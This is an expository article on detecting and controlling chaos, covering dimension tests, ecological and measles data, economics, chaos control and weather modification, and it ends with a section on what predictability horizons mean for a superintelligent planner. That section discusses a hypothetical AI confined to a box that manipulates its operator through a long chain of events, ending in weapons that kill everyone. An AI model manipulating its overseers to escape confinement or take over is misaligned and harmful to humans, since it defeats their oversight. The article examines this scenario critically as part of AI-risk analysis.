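The earlier values stand in for the unmeasured variables, as two successive positions of a pendulum give its speed. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that if the attractor has dimension d, a list of m ≥ 2d + 1 values is almost always enough to reconstruct it without distinct states falling on the same point. Fewer are often enough. The choice of τ matters a great deal with real data, though not with the endless, noise-free series that the theorem assumes. If τ is too short, the values in each list are nearly identical, and if it is too long, chaos has destroyed the connection between them.

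### How many dimensions can a short series reveal?

The most popular test of the 1980s measured the dimension of the reconstructed attractor. Let C(l) be the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance l of each other. On an attractor of dimension d,

C(l) ∝ lᵈ,

so the slope of a graph of log C against log l estimates d, which in this form is called the correlation dimension. White noise fills whatever space it is put in, and the slope keeps rising as the analyst increases m. For Lorenz's three equations, it levels off at the attractor's dimension, about 2.06.

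A slope is only meaningful over a reasonable range of distances. In 1992 Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle worked out what this requires, taking a factor of ten as the minimum range. A series of N points has about N²/2 pairs, and the share of them closer than a tenth of the attractor's width is roughly 10⁻ᵈ. At least one pair has to be that close. Leaving out the factor of two, this gives

d ≤ 2 log₁₀ N.

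Estimating a Lyapunov exponent is harder, because each point then needs close neighbours of its own. The same argument gives d ≤ log₁₀ N.

| Points in the series | Largest dimension anyone can measure | Largest dimension for a Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 |

A dimension estimate near or above the limit may reflect only the length of the series. Kugiumtzis and colleagues list two published estimates, 4.8 and 5.8, for a climate record of 230 values from marine sediment. Both exceed 4.7, the limit for 230 values, so neither is evidence that the climate is chaotic.

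Lyapunov exponents are also hard to estimate because noise, like chaos, drives neighbouring points apart. The direct method measures how fast pairs of neighbours separate, so noise can easily look like chaos. The Jacobian method instead fits a smooth rule to the data near each point and calculates how much that rule stretches small differences. Ellner, Gallant and colleagues (1991), in *Convergence Rates and Data Requirements for Jacobian-Based Estimates of Lyapunov Exponents*, showed that this estimate approaches the true value as the series gets longer, even if random shocks disturb the system.

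### Forecast decay, surrogates and the BDS test

In 1990, George Sugihara and Robert May proposed using forecasts to test for chaos. They used delay coordinates from the first half of a series to make analogue forecasts of the second half, then plotted the correlation between forecast and outcome against lead time. The correlation starts high and falls as lead time increases if the series is chaotic, but is imperfect and stays the same at every lead time if the series is a regular cycle with measurement error.

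Forecast accuracy also falls with lead time for some random series, so a decline does not prove chaos. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the last one plus a random shock. The best possible forecast then has a correlation with the outcome of 0.8 after one step, 0.51 after three and 0.17 after eight. Some noise with a long memory also has a low correlation dimension, so it can produce a false positive on the dimension test.

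Surrogate data help catch such cases. The analyst splits the series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up. The resulting surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the original but none of its nonlinear structure. If the original has a much lower dimension than hundreds of surrogates, or is much easier to forecast, a linear random process is unlikely to have produced it. A nonlinear random process still could have, so Kugiumtzis and colleagues overstate the result when they write that such a series cannot be random.

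Economists mostly used the BDS test, named after William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman. It asks whether successive values are independent. If they are, the share of pairs of m-value lists that match to within l at every position is

Cₘ(l) = C₁(l)ᵐ.

In the doubling map, about 2% of pairs of values lie within 0.01 of each other. If successive values were independent, only 0.04% of pairs would be that close both at first and one step later. The true share is about 1%, because values within 0.005 of each other stay within 0.01 after one doubling. A test based on this comparison is sensitive, but it responds to every kind of dependence. Analysts therefore fit a linear model first and apply the test to the residuals. A positive result then suggests some kind of nonlinearity, which need not be chaos.

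### Beetles and plankton in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid much of this ambiguity by changing the system. Robert Costantino and colleagues did so in 1997 with flour beetles, whose adults eat eggs and pupae. They used a model with one equation each for larvae, pupae and adults to predict which conditions would produce chaos. They then kept the death rate of adults artificially high and varied how many new adults joined each population. The populations changed from steady numbers to cycles to chaos, as the model had predicted. This is better evidence than a test on observational data can provide, though it shows only that beetle populations can be chaotic under conditions the experimenters imposed.

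Elisa Benincà and colleagues (2008) studied a more natural system, a food web from the Baltic Sea containing bacteria, several kinds of algae and the small animals that eat them. They kept it in a laboratory tank for more than 2,300 days and sampled it twice a week, collecting around 660 samples, far more than most ecologists ever get. Light and temperature stayed constant, but the numbers of each species varied by several orders of magnitude. The Lyapunov exponents were positive and similar for every species, and forecasts were useful for 15 to 30 days.

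### A survey of 172 wild populations

Before 2022, most surveys of wild populations found little or no chaos. One classified only a single series out of 634 as chaotic. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, suspected that the methods had missed it. Most earlier surveys had fitted models in which next year's population depends only on this year's, so they treated the effects of predators, competitors and weather as noise.

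The team first tried six methods on simulated series that were as short and noisy as ecological ones. Three methods were wrong more than half of the time on either the chaotic or the non-chaotic series, including the direct Lyapunov estimate, which found chaos in 66% of the series that had none. The team applied the other three to 172 series from a global database, each with 30 to 197 observations:

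| Method | Chaotic series missed | False alarms | Wild populations classed as chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Lyapunov estimate | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |

Recurrence quantification measures patterns in how often the system returns near earlier states. Permutation entropy measures how varied the rank orders of successive values are. When Rogers and colleagues restricted the Jacobian method to one dimension, the share of time series it classified as chaotic dropped from 34% to 9.9%, which largely explains why earlier studies found chaos less often. Aaron King, an ecologist, told Quanta Magazine in 2022 that the team "went looking for [chaos] in a more sensible way".

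The Jacobian method misses chaos far more often than it falsely detects it, so the true share among populations like these may be higher than 34%. Correcting for both error rates gives (0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04), or about 45%. Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* also says the published figure is probably conservative. But the error rates come from simulated models, so the correction is reliable only if those models resemble real populations.

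The share was 81% for plant plankton, 77% for animal plankton, 43% for insects, 29% for fish, 18% for birds and 16% for mammals. Errors grew more slowly in heavier species. The Lyapunov exponent was roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass, so an animal a million times heavier has a Lyapunov time about ten times as long. The same relation held in laboratory experiments, so the field results are less likely to be an artefact of noisy counts.

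Other figures in the survey are reasons for more caution. Of the 34 plankton series, 33 came from one place, and so did 15 of the 17 fish series. When the team counted places instead of series, 12 of 57 (21%) were chaotic. Of the series with at least 70 observations, 58% were chaotic, but many of these were plankton. Among long series for other organisms, with fewer than four generations between counts, 40% were chaotic.

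The Eckmann–Ruelle limit is also a problem, because 30 to 197 observations are too few to reliably measure a Lyapunov exponent on an attractor of more than about 1.5 to 2.3 dimensions, and many ecosystems probably have more. Rogers and colleagues accept that their exponents describe a population's behavior during the survey period and may not hold in the long run. They rely on the sign of the exponent, which was correct most of the time in their simulations. That seems enough to reject the view that chaos is very rare, but not to classify any particular bird or fish population with confidence.

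### The measles debate

Measles data are much better than those for most wildlife because doctors reported cases for decades. The mechanism is also simple. Each epidemic leaves fewer people without immunity, births add more, and school terms make transmission rise and fall with the seasons. In 1990 Lars Olsen and William Schaffer compared case records with epidemic models and argued that measles is inherently chaotic, while chickenpox roughly follows a yearly cycle. Sugihara and May's forecasting test showed the same difference between the two diseases in New York.

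However, the models became chaotic only if transmission varied very strongly between seasons, and then so few people were infected between epidemics that the disease would have died out, even in large cities. Something similar happens in Niger, where large seasonal migrations cause irregular outbreaks and measles repeatedly disappears between them. But measles persisted in the large cities of Europe and North America, so many epidemiologists concluded that its dynamics there could not be chaotic.

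Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, found a way out of this difficulty. They fitted one model to 40 cities in the United States (1920–40) and 40 in England and Wales (1944–64). Let I be the number of infected people, S the number without immunity, N the population and B the number of births, all in steps of two weeks. The expected number of new cases and the new number of people without immunity are

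I(t + 1) = β(t) I(t)^0.975 S(t)/N(t)

S(t + 1) = S(t) + B(t) − I(t + 1).

The team estimated the seasonal pattern of the transmission rate β(t) for each city. Every city in England and Wales had a negative Lyapunov exponent, and measles there mostly came in regular two-year cycles. Most of the American cities had a positive exponent. The seasonal swings were about equally strong in both places, but the summer period of low transmission lasted longer in the United States. In simulations for Los Angeles, lengthening that period was enough to cause chaos without the deep troughs that would wipe out the disease. The team suspects that longer school holidays were responsible but had no records to check.

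This is the best evidence of chaos in any human epidemic, because the same model, fitted to the same disease, was chaotic in one country and not in the other. But the exponents are properties of the fitted equations, so an error in those equations could change the exponents' sign.

In England and Wales, the model reproduced the epidemics of the next 20 years from a wide range of starting estimates. It could also match 20 years of epidemics in American cities, but only if it started from particular numbers of infected and non-immune people, which nobody could have estimated accurately enough in advance. As with Vonich and Hakim's fits to past weather, a good match found afterwards does not mean that anyone could have made the forecast.

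In *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022) measured how soon forecasts deteriorate, using an epidemic model of the same type as Dalziel's and a statistical method that learns from past cases in several cities. For London before vaccination, both generally became less accurate from about 16 weeks ahead. For London in 1985–94, when vaccination had made outbreaks small and irregular, both forecast poorly beyond eight weeks. Chaos could explain the shorter range, but so could chance, which matters more when few people are infected. For New York in 1932–45, where the dynamics were mildly chaotic, the statistical method may have done better than the epidemic model.

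Predictability can also change within a single time series, and one exponent for the whole series would not show the change. *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (2019) calculated the permutation entropy of measles cases in Texas over moving one-year windows. At times the series was nearly as disordered as random noise, and at others it was much closer to a regular cycle.

### Why economists found nonlinearity but not chaos

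Simple economic models can be chaotic, and in the 1980s many economists hoped to find a few exact rules behind the economy's apparent randomness. In 1988 William Barnett and Ping Chen reported chaos in measures of the US money supply. James Ramsey, Chera Sayers and Philip Rothman reanalysed the data and disagreed, largely because the series was so short. Also in 1988, Brock and Sayers examined US employment, industrial production and other series, and found nonlinearity in several but only weak evidence of chaos.

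Stock prices gave a similar result. The BDS test clearly showed that returns are not independent from day to day or week to week, but a simpler explanation than chaos is that large price moves tend to follow large price moves. In the standard GARCH model, chance determines whether a price rises or falls, while the likely size of the move depends on recent moves. Such a series is random and nonlinear, and it fails the BDS test without being chaotic.

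Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1995), in *Robustness of nonlinearity and chaos tests to measurement error*, found that results for the same economic data could change with the test, the length of the sample and how the data were aggregated. Nobody could say which result was right for real data, so the same group used simulated series in *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos* (1997). An organiser generated ten series from five processes, with 380 or 2,000 values in each series, and sent them without labels to experts in five different tests. One process was chaotic, one was linear and random, and three were nonlinear and random. Only one of the tests, a Lyapunov estimate of the Jacobian type, was a test for chaos itself. The others were tests for broader properties such as nonlinearity or dependence, so two tests could give different results for a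 series without either being wrong.

Barnett and Serletis (1998) reviewed the evidence on chaos in asset prices in *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos*, and questioned whether dynamical systems theory had practical use in finance. The subject has advanced little since. Barnett and Han (2025) reprint the 1997 competition with a new overview in *A Competition among Time Series Tests for Nonlinearity*.

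Short records are one reason chaos is hard to detect in an economy. Forty years of quarterly output provide 160 values, enough to estimate a Lyapunov exponent only if the attractor has at most 2.2 dimensions. Daily share prices provide thousands of values, but a market with millions of traders probably has too many dimensions even for those records, and news disturbs it constantly. Laws, technology and central-bank policy also change, so early and late parts of a long record may describe different systems. Even convincing evidence of chaos in the data would not prove that the economy itself is chaotic, because the chaos could come from an outside influence such as the weather.

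These results leave open whether economies are chaotic, because the tests could not have detected chaos in hundreds of dimensions. They could have detected a simple, nearly noise-free mechanism with two or three variables, and they did not find one.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are designed to make better use of short, noisy records. *Ordinal Spectrum* (Chavez and Martínez, 2025) replaces the measurements with their rank orders. Three successive values, for example, can come in six orders. The method then searches the sequence of orders for rhythms that do not appear in 500 surrogates. It reliably recognised chaos in the logistic map from about 500 values, ten times as many as an annual wildlife survey provides in 50 years.

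The method rejected a linear random process for monthly measles cases in Copenhagen from 1927 to 1968. Chavez and Martínez take this as support for chaos, but the support is weak because measles is also nonlinear in England and Wales, where Dalziel and colleagues found only negative exponents.

Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, train a reservoir computer to predict the series and use the squared correlation between prediction and outcome as the criterion. Their cross-prediction scheme is meant to keep noise that is correlated over time from looking predictable, and they report that it tolerates measurement noise and limited data. The analyst does not have to choose a delay or an embedding dimension, which removes one source of disagreement. But a high score can only rule out noise, not prove chaos, because regular cycles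 are also easy to predict.

*Chaotic and Stochastic Components in an Influenza Surveillance Series* (2026) reports a mixture of chaos and noise in influenza data, with less chaos during the COVID-19 lockdown. This needs confirmation from other places because it comes from a single series whose behaviour changed abruptly.

### What a verdict is worth to a forecaster

A positive result is more trustworthy when chaos is more common. If 10 of 100 populations are chaotic, the Jacobian method's error rates imply that about seven of them will test positive, along with about four of the other 90, so roughly one positive in three is false. If 45 of the 100 are chaotic, only about 6% of the positives are false, but one negative in five is a chaotic population that the test missed.

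Finding chaos is partly good news, because some of the apparent noise then follows a rule, and a forecaster who learns the rule can predict the near future. In Rogers and colleagues' survey, the chaotic populations varied more than the others but were slightly easier to predict. Rogers told SciTechDaily that fisheries managers who ignore chaos could miss out on short-term forecasts and be overconfident about long-term ones. Managers should also not expect a chaotic fish stock to settle at a fixed level if they leave it alone.

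A system that tests negative for chaos may still be unpredictable. Frequent random shocks can ruin a forecast as quickly as chaos does, and even perfect counts of today's population would not help, because the shocks have not happened yet. The test may also have missed chaos because the series was too short, the system had too many dimensions, or the counts were too far apart. An insect population with a Lyapunov time of two months looks random to someone who counts it once a year, but weekly counts might make it predictable for a month or more.

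## Can a system be controlled if it cannot be predicted?

Controlling a system requires a forecast only as far ahead as the next correction. Someone balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but can keep it up for much longer than that. People take about 0.2 seconds to react to what they see. In that time, the tilt of a 1.2-metre broom roughly doubles, and a small movement of the hand can still correct it. A pencil's tilt grows about sixfold in the same time, which is why hardly anyone can balance one.

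The horizon formula still applies if Δ stands for the largest deviation that the controller can reverse, instead of the largest error that a user will tolerate. If δ is the error in the measured state, the next correction has to take effect within

τ = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

A controller that always meets this deadline can keep working for any number of Lyapunov times. A broom is unstable without being chaotic, but the same reasoning applies to chaotic systems.

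### Holding a chaotic system on a cycle

A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many cycles. A state exactly on one would repeat forever, but the slightest deviation grows. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to hold a system on such a cycle with small changes to one parameter.

The experimenter first records the system and looks for near-repeats, which reveal the short cycles. Delay embedding makes this possible without knowing the equations. The experimenter then picks a useful cycle and measures how fast nearby states leave it and how far it shifts when the parameter changes slightly. The experimenter waits until the state happens to come close to the cycle, and changes the parameter just enough to bring the next state back. Each later step needs only another small change.

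The logistic map, written as rx(1 − x) with r = 4, shows how this works. Its simplest useful cycle is the single value 0.75, which the map leaves unchanged. A small deviation d from 0.75 doubles and changes sign at each step. Raising r by q raises the next value by about 0.1875q, so the two effects cancel if

q = 2d/0.1875 ≈ 10.7d.

If the experimenter can change r by at most 1%, or 0.04, this works only when x is within 0.00375 of 0.75. That happens about once in 180 steps. Starting from 0.753, the map gives:

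| Step | x without control | x with control | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7530 | 0.7530 | +0.0320 |
| 1 | 0.7440 | 0.7499 | −0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.7619 | 0.7500 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.7256 | 0.7500 | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.7965 | 0.7500 | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.6485 | 0.7500 | Almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.9118 | 0.7500 | Almost 0 |

With a measurement error of 0.0001, the deviation would become too large for the permitted change in r to correct after five steps, so the system needs a correction at least every five steps.

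In this map, halving the largest permitted nudge doubles the wait for the state to come close enough to the cycle to be controlled. Ott and his colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, which has two variables, so the state has to be close to the cycle in a second direction as well. Their formula implies that nudges a tenth as large take about 15 times as long to gain control. Random noise does not interrupt control as long as each disturbance is smaller than the deviation the nudge can correct. A larger disturbance knocks the state off the cycle, and the state then wanders chaotically until it comes close again.

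Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage in controlling a system. If a machine runs in a regular cycle, a small parameter change only alters that cycle slightly, whereas small changes to a chaotic machine let the operator choose among many different cycles and switch between them.

Within months, Mark Spano and two colleagues made the method work in a laboratory on a thin magnetic ribbon that buckled chaotically in an oscillating field. By making small changes to the field, they held the ribbon in a cycle that repeated after one swing or after two, and they could switch between the two cycles. Ott and Spano's 1995 paper, also titled *Controlling Chaos*, lists later experiments on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue.

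In very fast systems, calculating the nudge can take as long as a whole cycle. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with this by calculating the nudge one or more cycles ahead. This makes the nudge less accurate, because the measurement error grows during the delay. In the map above, the error would double with each step.

### How much information does control take?

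For a linear system, control theorists can calculate the exact rate at which a controller needs information to keep its uncertainty from growing. Suppose a system triples its state at every step, and the controller can then add a correction of any size. If the controller knows the state to within an interval one unit wide, one step later that interval is three units wide. One bit of information halves it to 1.5 units, which is still wider than at the start, while two bits reduce it to 0.75 units. To keep the interval from widening over time, the controller needs at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per step on average.

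This is the data-rate theorem. If the system multiplies deviations in its independent directions by factors a₁, a₂ and so on at each step, then the controller needs information at a rate of

R > Σ log₂|aᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum includes only the factors larger than 1 in size. A system with factors of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1.58 + 0.58, or about 2.17 bits per step. The third direction needs none, because deviations there shrink by themselves.

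*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extends the theorem to wireless links that sometimes fail. In the tripling system, every lost message multiplies the squared error by nine. If more than one message in nine is lost at random, the average squared error therefore grows without limit, even if the average data rate is high and every message that arrives is exact.

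The original theorem assumes that a sensor has measured the state perfectly and that the communication link is the bottleneck. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same minimum applies to the information in the measurements themselves. It also shows that reaching the minimum may not be enough, because measurements can narrow the state down to two tiny regions far apart, which counts as a lot of information but leaves a large error.

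Model error also raises the data rate needed for control, a problem that *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) examines. If the tripling factor could be anything from 2.9 to 3.1, each step adds uncertainty that grows with the state's distance from zero, and the controller needs extra bits to remove it.

For chaotic systems, the entropy rate suggests a similar minimum for the information a controller needs. The two minimums agree for the logistic map near 0.75, where deviations double at each step and the controller needs one bit per step. But *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) cautions that a rate calculated from Lyapunov exponents is not necessarily the threshold for controlling a nonlinear system.

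If the large-scale weather had 10,000 unstable directions, each with errors that doubled every two days, a controller would need at least 5,000 bits of information a day, less than a short email contains. Satellites already send far more. But the theorem counts only information about the unstable directions, and it assumes that the controller can push as hard as necessary in every one of them. For the weather, the second condition is much harder to meet.

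### How ISEE-3 reached a comet

Small pushes can control an unstable system when the forecasts are good, as they did for the spacecraft ISEE-3. NASA launched it in 1978 into an orbit around a point 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, where the gravity of the Earth and Sun keeps a spacecraft in step with the Earth. The orbit is unstable, with small deviations doubling in about 16 days. According to eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE*, controllers corrected it 15 times in four years, on average every 82 days. A deviation can grow more than thirtyfold in that time, but the average correction was only 2 metres per second.

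In June 1982 ISEE-3 had enough fuel left to change its speed by about 310 metres per second, not much more than the speed of an airliner. Robert Farquhar of NASA had found a way to send it to Comet Giacobini–Zinner. A small push moved it out of its orbit and back towards the Earth, and the Moon's gravity then redirected it on each of five flybys. The last, on 22 December 1983, passed only about 120 km above the surface and threw the spacecraft out of the Earth–Moon system. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. This took 15 engine firings according to eoPortal, but 37 according to LePage in *The ICE mission*. In 2008 the spacecraft still had enough fuel to change its speed by 150 metres per second.

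A rough calculation shows that one such flyby can amplify a small push about 500 times. If a spacecraft approaches the Moon at 1 km per second and passes 120 km above it, a push of 1 cm per second 30 days earlier shifts its path by about 26 km. The Moon's gravity then turns that shift into a change in velocity of about 5 metres per second.

A flyby magnifies errors by the same factor. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) gives the tracking accuracy as 0.3–2 cm per second in speed and 0.1–10 km in position. Errors of that size grow to metres per second in a close flyby, so the controllers had to remeasure and correct the path after each pass.

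ISEE-3 also shows that control requires a working engine as well as a good forecast. In 1986 controllers aimed it at a flyby of the Moon in August 2014, and it arrived on time. A private team had regained contact and needed to change its velocity by only 7 metres per second to bring it back into orbit near the Earth. But the gas that pushed fuel into the thrusters had gone, so the engines delivered only about 0.15 metres per second, and the spacecraft flew on around the Sun.

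### From von Neumann to Japan's Moonshot programme

The mathematician John von Neumann, who led the project behind the first computer weather forecasts, also hoped to control the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk from around 1950 in which von Neumann said that people would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones, using small disturbances in carefully chosen places. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed a similar system, which would use weather forecasting methods to calculate a series of small, precise interventions. In 2021 the Japanese government made weather control a goal of its Moonshot research programme, aiming to reduce the damage from extreme wind and rain by 2050.

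Many computer studies of weather control have made it look too easy. Researchers run a simulation, change something early on, and show that the storm turns out weaker. A real controller would have only a forecast. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that these studies instead treat the uncontrolled run as a known future, even beyond the predictability horizon.

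Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, designed a fairer test. One run of Lorenz's three equations stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of this run, every 0.08 time units, and used them to start three forecasts. The aim was to keep the state on one side of the attractor. If any forecast crossed to the other side, the controller nudged the run at each of the next seven time steps. The difference between a forecast that crossed and one that did not determined the direction of the nudges.

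Nudges of 0.05 kept the state on one side of the attractor in 39 of 40 trials, even though the controller's estimate of the state was typically off by 0.32. Each trial lasted 80 time units, or more than 70 Lyapunov times, but the forecasts covered only about three units. Nudges of 0.02 almost always failed. Nudges of 0.5 worked in only about half the trials, because nudges that large did harm when they weren't needed. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops of the attractor, because a crossing takes more than two loops to develop.

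Surprisingly, nudges much smaller than the uncertainty can work. A nudge of size ε grows to εe^(λT) after time T, but the uncertainty δ grows to δe^(λT), so acting earlier does not improve the ratio between them. If a storm has a 50% chance of hitting a city, one nudge an eighth as large as the uncertainty reduces this to about 45%. A single tiny disturbance, such as a butterfly's wingbeat, might change the weather, but nobody could use it to produce the weather they want. Miyoshi and Sun's controller succeeded by nudging repeatedly, since a warning four loops ahead left time for up to 37 rounds of measuring and nudging.

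In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used the same approach, with incomplete measurements, to prevent extreme values in a larger model. Yohei Sawada found in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) that longer forecasts allow smaller nudges, because each nudge has more time to grow.

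### A simulated tropical cyclone

In October 2025, Sawada and colleagues reported the first such experiment with a realistic weather model. They simulated one idealised tropical cyclone on a 5 km grid, with 100 forecasts to represent the controller's uncertainty. Every hour for three days, the controller used one-hour forecasts to calculate where to remove water vapour from the lowest 500 metres of air. The goal was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hPa.

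The best places to intervene were about 250 km from the storm's centre. Drier air there weakened the tall thunderstorms around the eye, which supply the storm with heat. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, but not in the one with the smallest intervention area. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 km², whereas an earlier study found that cooling the sea surface would require covering around 100,000 km².

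The interventions are still enormous. Removing half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air over 1,000 km² would mean extracting nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Condensing that much in an hour would release heat at a rate of about 200 gigawatts. Sawada and his colleagues suggest reducing evaporation instead, perhaps with a thin chemical film on the sea, but they do not claim that this is feasible. The film would have to cut evaporation by 25–50% over a target area that moves every hour.

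The experiment is also weak evidence that chaos makes storms easy to control. A nudge has little time to grow in one hour, so much of the effect probably came from repeatedly cutting the storm's supply of moisture. The controller had wind measurements accurate to 0.1 metres per second at every other grid point, far better than any real network provides. It also used the same model that simulated the storm, so there was no model error. A real controller with a flawed model could push a storm the wrong way.

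Steering larger weather systems would take even more energy. Heating the lower half of the atmosphere by about 0.04 °C, an eighth of the typical temperature error in today's analyses, over a square 1,000 km on each side would take about 16 hours of the world's electricity production. Methods that redirect sunlight or trigger condensation could need much less, but nobody has shown that they can produce the intended change where it is needed.

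### Did the intervention work?

Even a successful intervention would be hard to recognise. From 1961 to 1971, American aircraft seeded four hurricanes with silver iodide, most of them under Project STORMFURY, which ran until 1981. Some of the storms weakened afterwards. Researchers later found that hurricanes often change in the same way without seeding, and the project never established that seeding had an effect.

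A simulation can be rerun without the nudge, but a real storm happens only once, so it can only be compared with a forecast of what it would have done. If seeding reduced a hurricane's wind speed by 10%, and forecasts of that speed had a typical error of 15%, a trial would need about 35 seeded and 35 unseeded storms for a good chance of detecting the effect. Nobody could tell whether an intervention had caused a flood somewhere else a month later, because a month is beyond the predictability horizon. Miyoshi and Sun call for social, ethical and legal agreement before anyone tries this on real weather.

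## What do these horizons imply for a superintelligent planner?

"Superintelligence" usually means a machine that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the word for anything with unlimited intelligence, computing power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics. Even such a machine could predict a chaotic system only for a limited time. How much this would hinder it depends on how far it could extend each horizon and how many of its plans would need exact forecasts.

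### A millionfold better starting state

Suppose a superintelligent planner could measure a system's starting state a million times more accurately than today's instruments do. If errors grow exponentially, its forecast would last about 20 doubling times longer, or 13.8 Lyapunov times, because a million is about 2²⁰.

| System | Lyapunov time | Extra forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, 20 cm arms | Roughly 0.1 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
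| Weather, if errors always doubled every two days | 2.9 days | 40 days |
| Hyperion's rotation | About 30 days | 14 months |
| Inner planets, ignoring asteroids and stars | About 5 million years | 69 million years |

Heninger and Johnson also point out these logarithmic returns. They guess that weather forecasts have improved steadily because computing power grew exponentially while each extra day of forecast became exponentially harder to gain.

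The improvement extends a forecast much less near a finite horizon. In turbulence with a −5/3 slope, it makes the forecast a third longer if the initial error is half the tolerance, but only 1% longer if the error is already a tenth of the tolerance. Craig and Selz's estimate implies that weather forecasts could reach about a week further than today's, rather than 40 days further.

The improvement would also be very expensive, because it would take about a trillion times as many independent observations.

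### What can thinking improve?

Even without new observations, a superintelligent planner could improve forecasts by removing errors in the model and making better use of existing data. If weather errors double every two days, a model that adds 1.7 metres of error a day to the 500 hPa height eventually degrades the forecast about as much as a starting error of 5 metres. If a forecast has both errors, perfect equations would extend its range by about two days. Also halving the starting error, by combining the same observations better, would add two more.

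Further gains of this kind are probably possible, since machine learning has already improved weather forecasts without new instruments. A superintelligence might also design better instruments, choose better places to measure, and discover slow or averaged quantities that stay predictable for longer.

Some uncertainty would remain no matter how intelligent the planner was. It could not remove molecular and quantum noise, or deduce the result of a random event in advance. It also could not announce a correct forecast to people determined to do the opposite of whatever it predicted.

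Some predictions fail for reasons other than chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives earthquakes as an example. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years. Earthquakes are hard to predict because scientists cannot easily measure what happens inside a fault and because rocks break quickly. Markets are hard to predict because traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears.

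### The argument for ceilings

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a machine might not do much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that chaos creates tasks of the second sort. Many skills depend on predicting the result of each possible action. If the result is chaotic, extra intelligence soon stops improving the prediction, and therefore the skill.

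AI Impacts applies this to a familiar kind of story about dangerous AI. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons that kill everyone. The AI foresaw the whole chain, which no human could have understood. Each event in such a plan depends on exactly how the previous one turned out. At some point, the plan will involve a chaotic process whose outcome the AI could not have predicted.

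The argument against plans of this kind is convincing, but AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's concerns about AI depend on such plans. Heninger and Johnson also accept that a superintelligence could often predict a chaotic system's statistics, perhaps better than people can. They add that statistical prediction fails if the statistics drift unpredictably, or if the system can settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts.

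They claim more broadly that any chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence". This is true of forecasting the system's exact state, but it isn't necessarily true of everything one might do with the system. An insurer can profit from knowing how often hurricanes strike without knowing when the next one will, and a skilled pinball player can avoid the chaotic part of the board.

### Brains, copies and manipulation

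AI Impacts concludes, more tentatively, that even the most accurate copy of a person's brain physically possible would not follow the original for more than a second. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. Where neurons are chaotic, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. In recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity, researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise outside unusual cases such as an epileptic seizure.

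This treats the Lyapunov time as if it were the horizon. With a Lyapunov time of one second, a copy accurate to 1% would lose track of the original in about 4.6 seconds, and one accurate to a millionth in about 14 seconds. Both times are far too short for predicting someone's exact thoughts next week, so the conclusion still holds. AI Impacts also lists reasons why people are often predictable anyway. Some behaviour does not depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, and some depends only on stable averages. People also predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's position.

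Chaos may make it harder to emulate a brain, that is, to simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Estimates of the computing power required range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second, depending largely on how much detail the simulation needs. If proteins magnify differences between atoms, and neurons magnify differences between proteins, then no simulation, however detailed, could predict what the original brain would have done.

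An emulation can still be useful without predicting the original. A weather model diverges from the real weather within a few weeks but continues to produce realistic weather. A simulated person might similarly diverge from the original and still think and talk like them. AI Impacts accepts that this might be possible, but warns that the range of possible behaviour may be too large to sample or may change chaotically.

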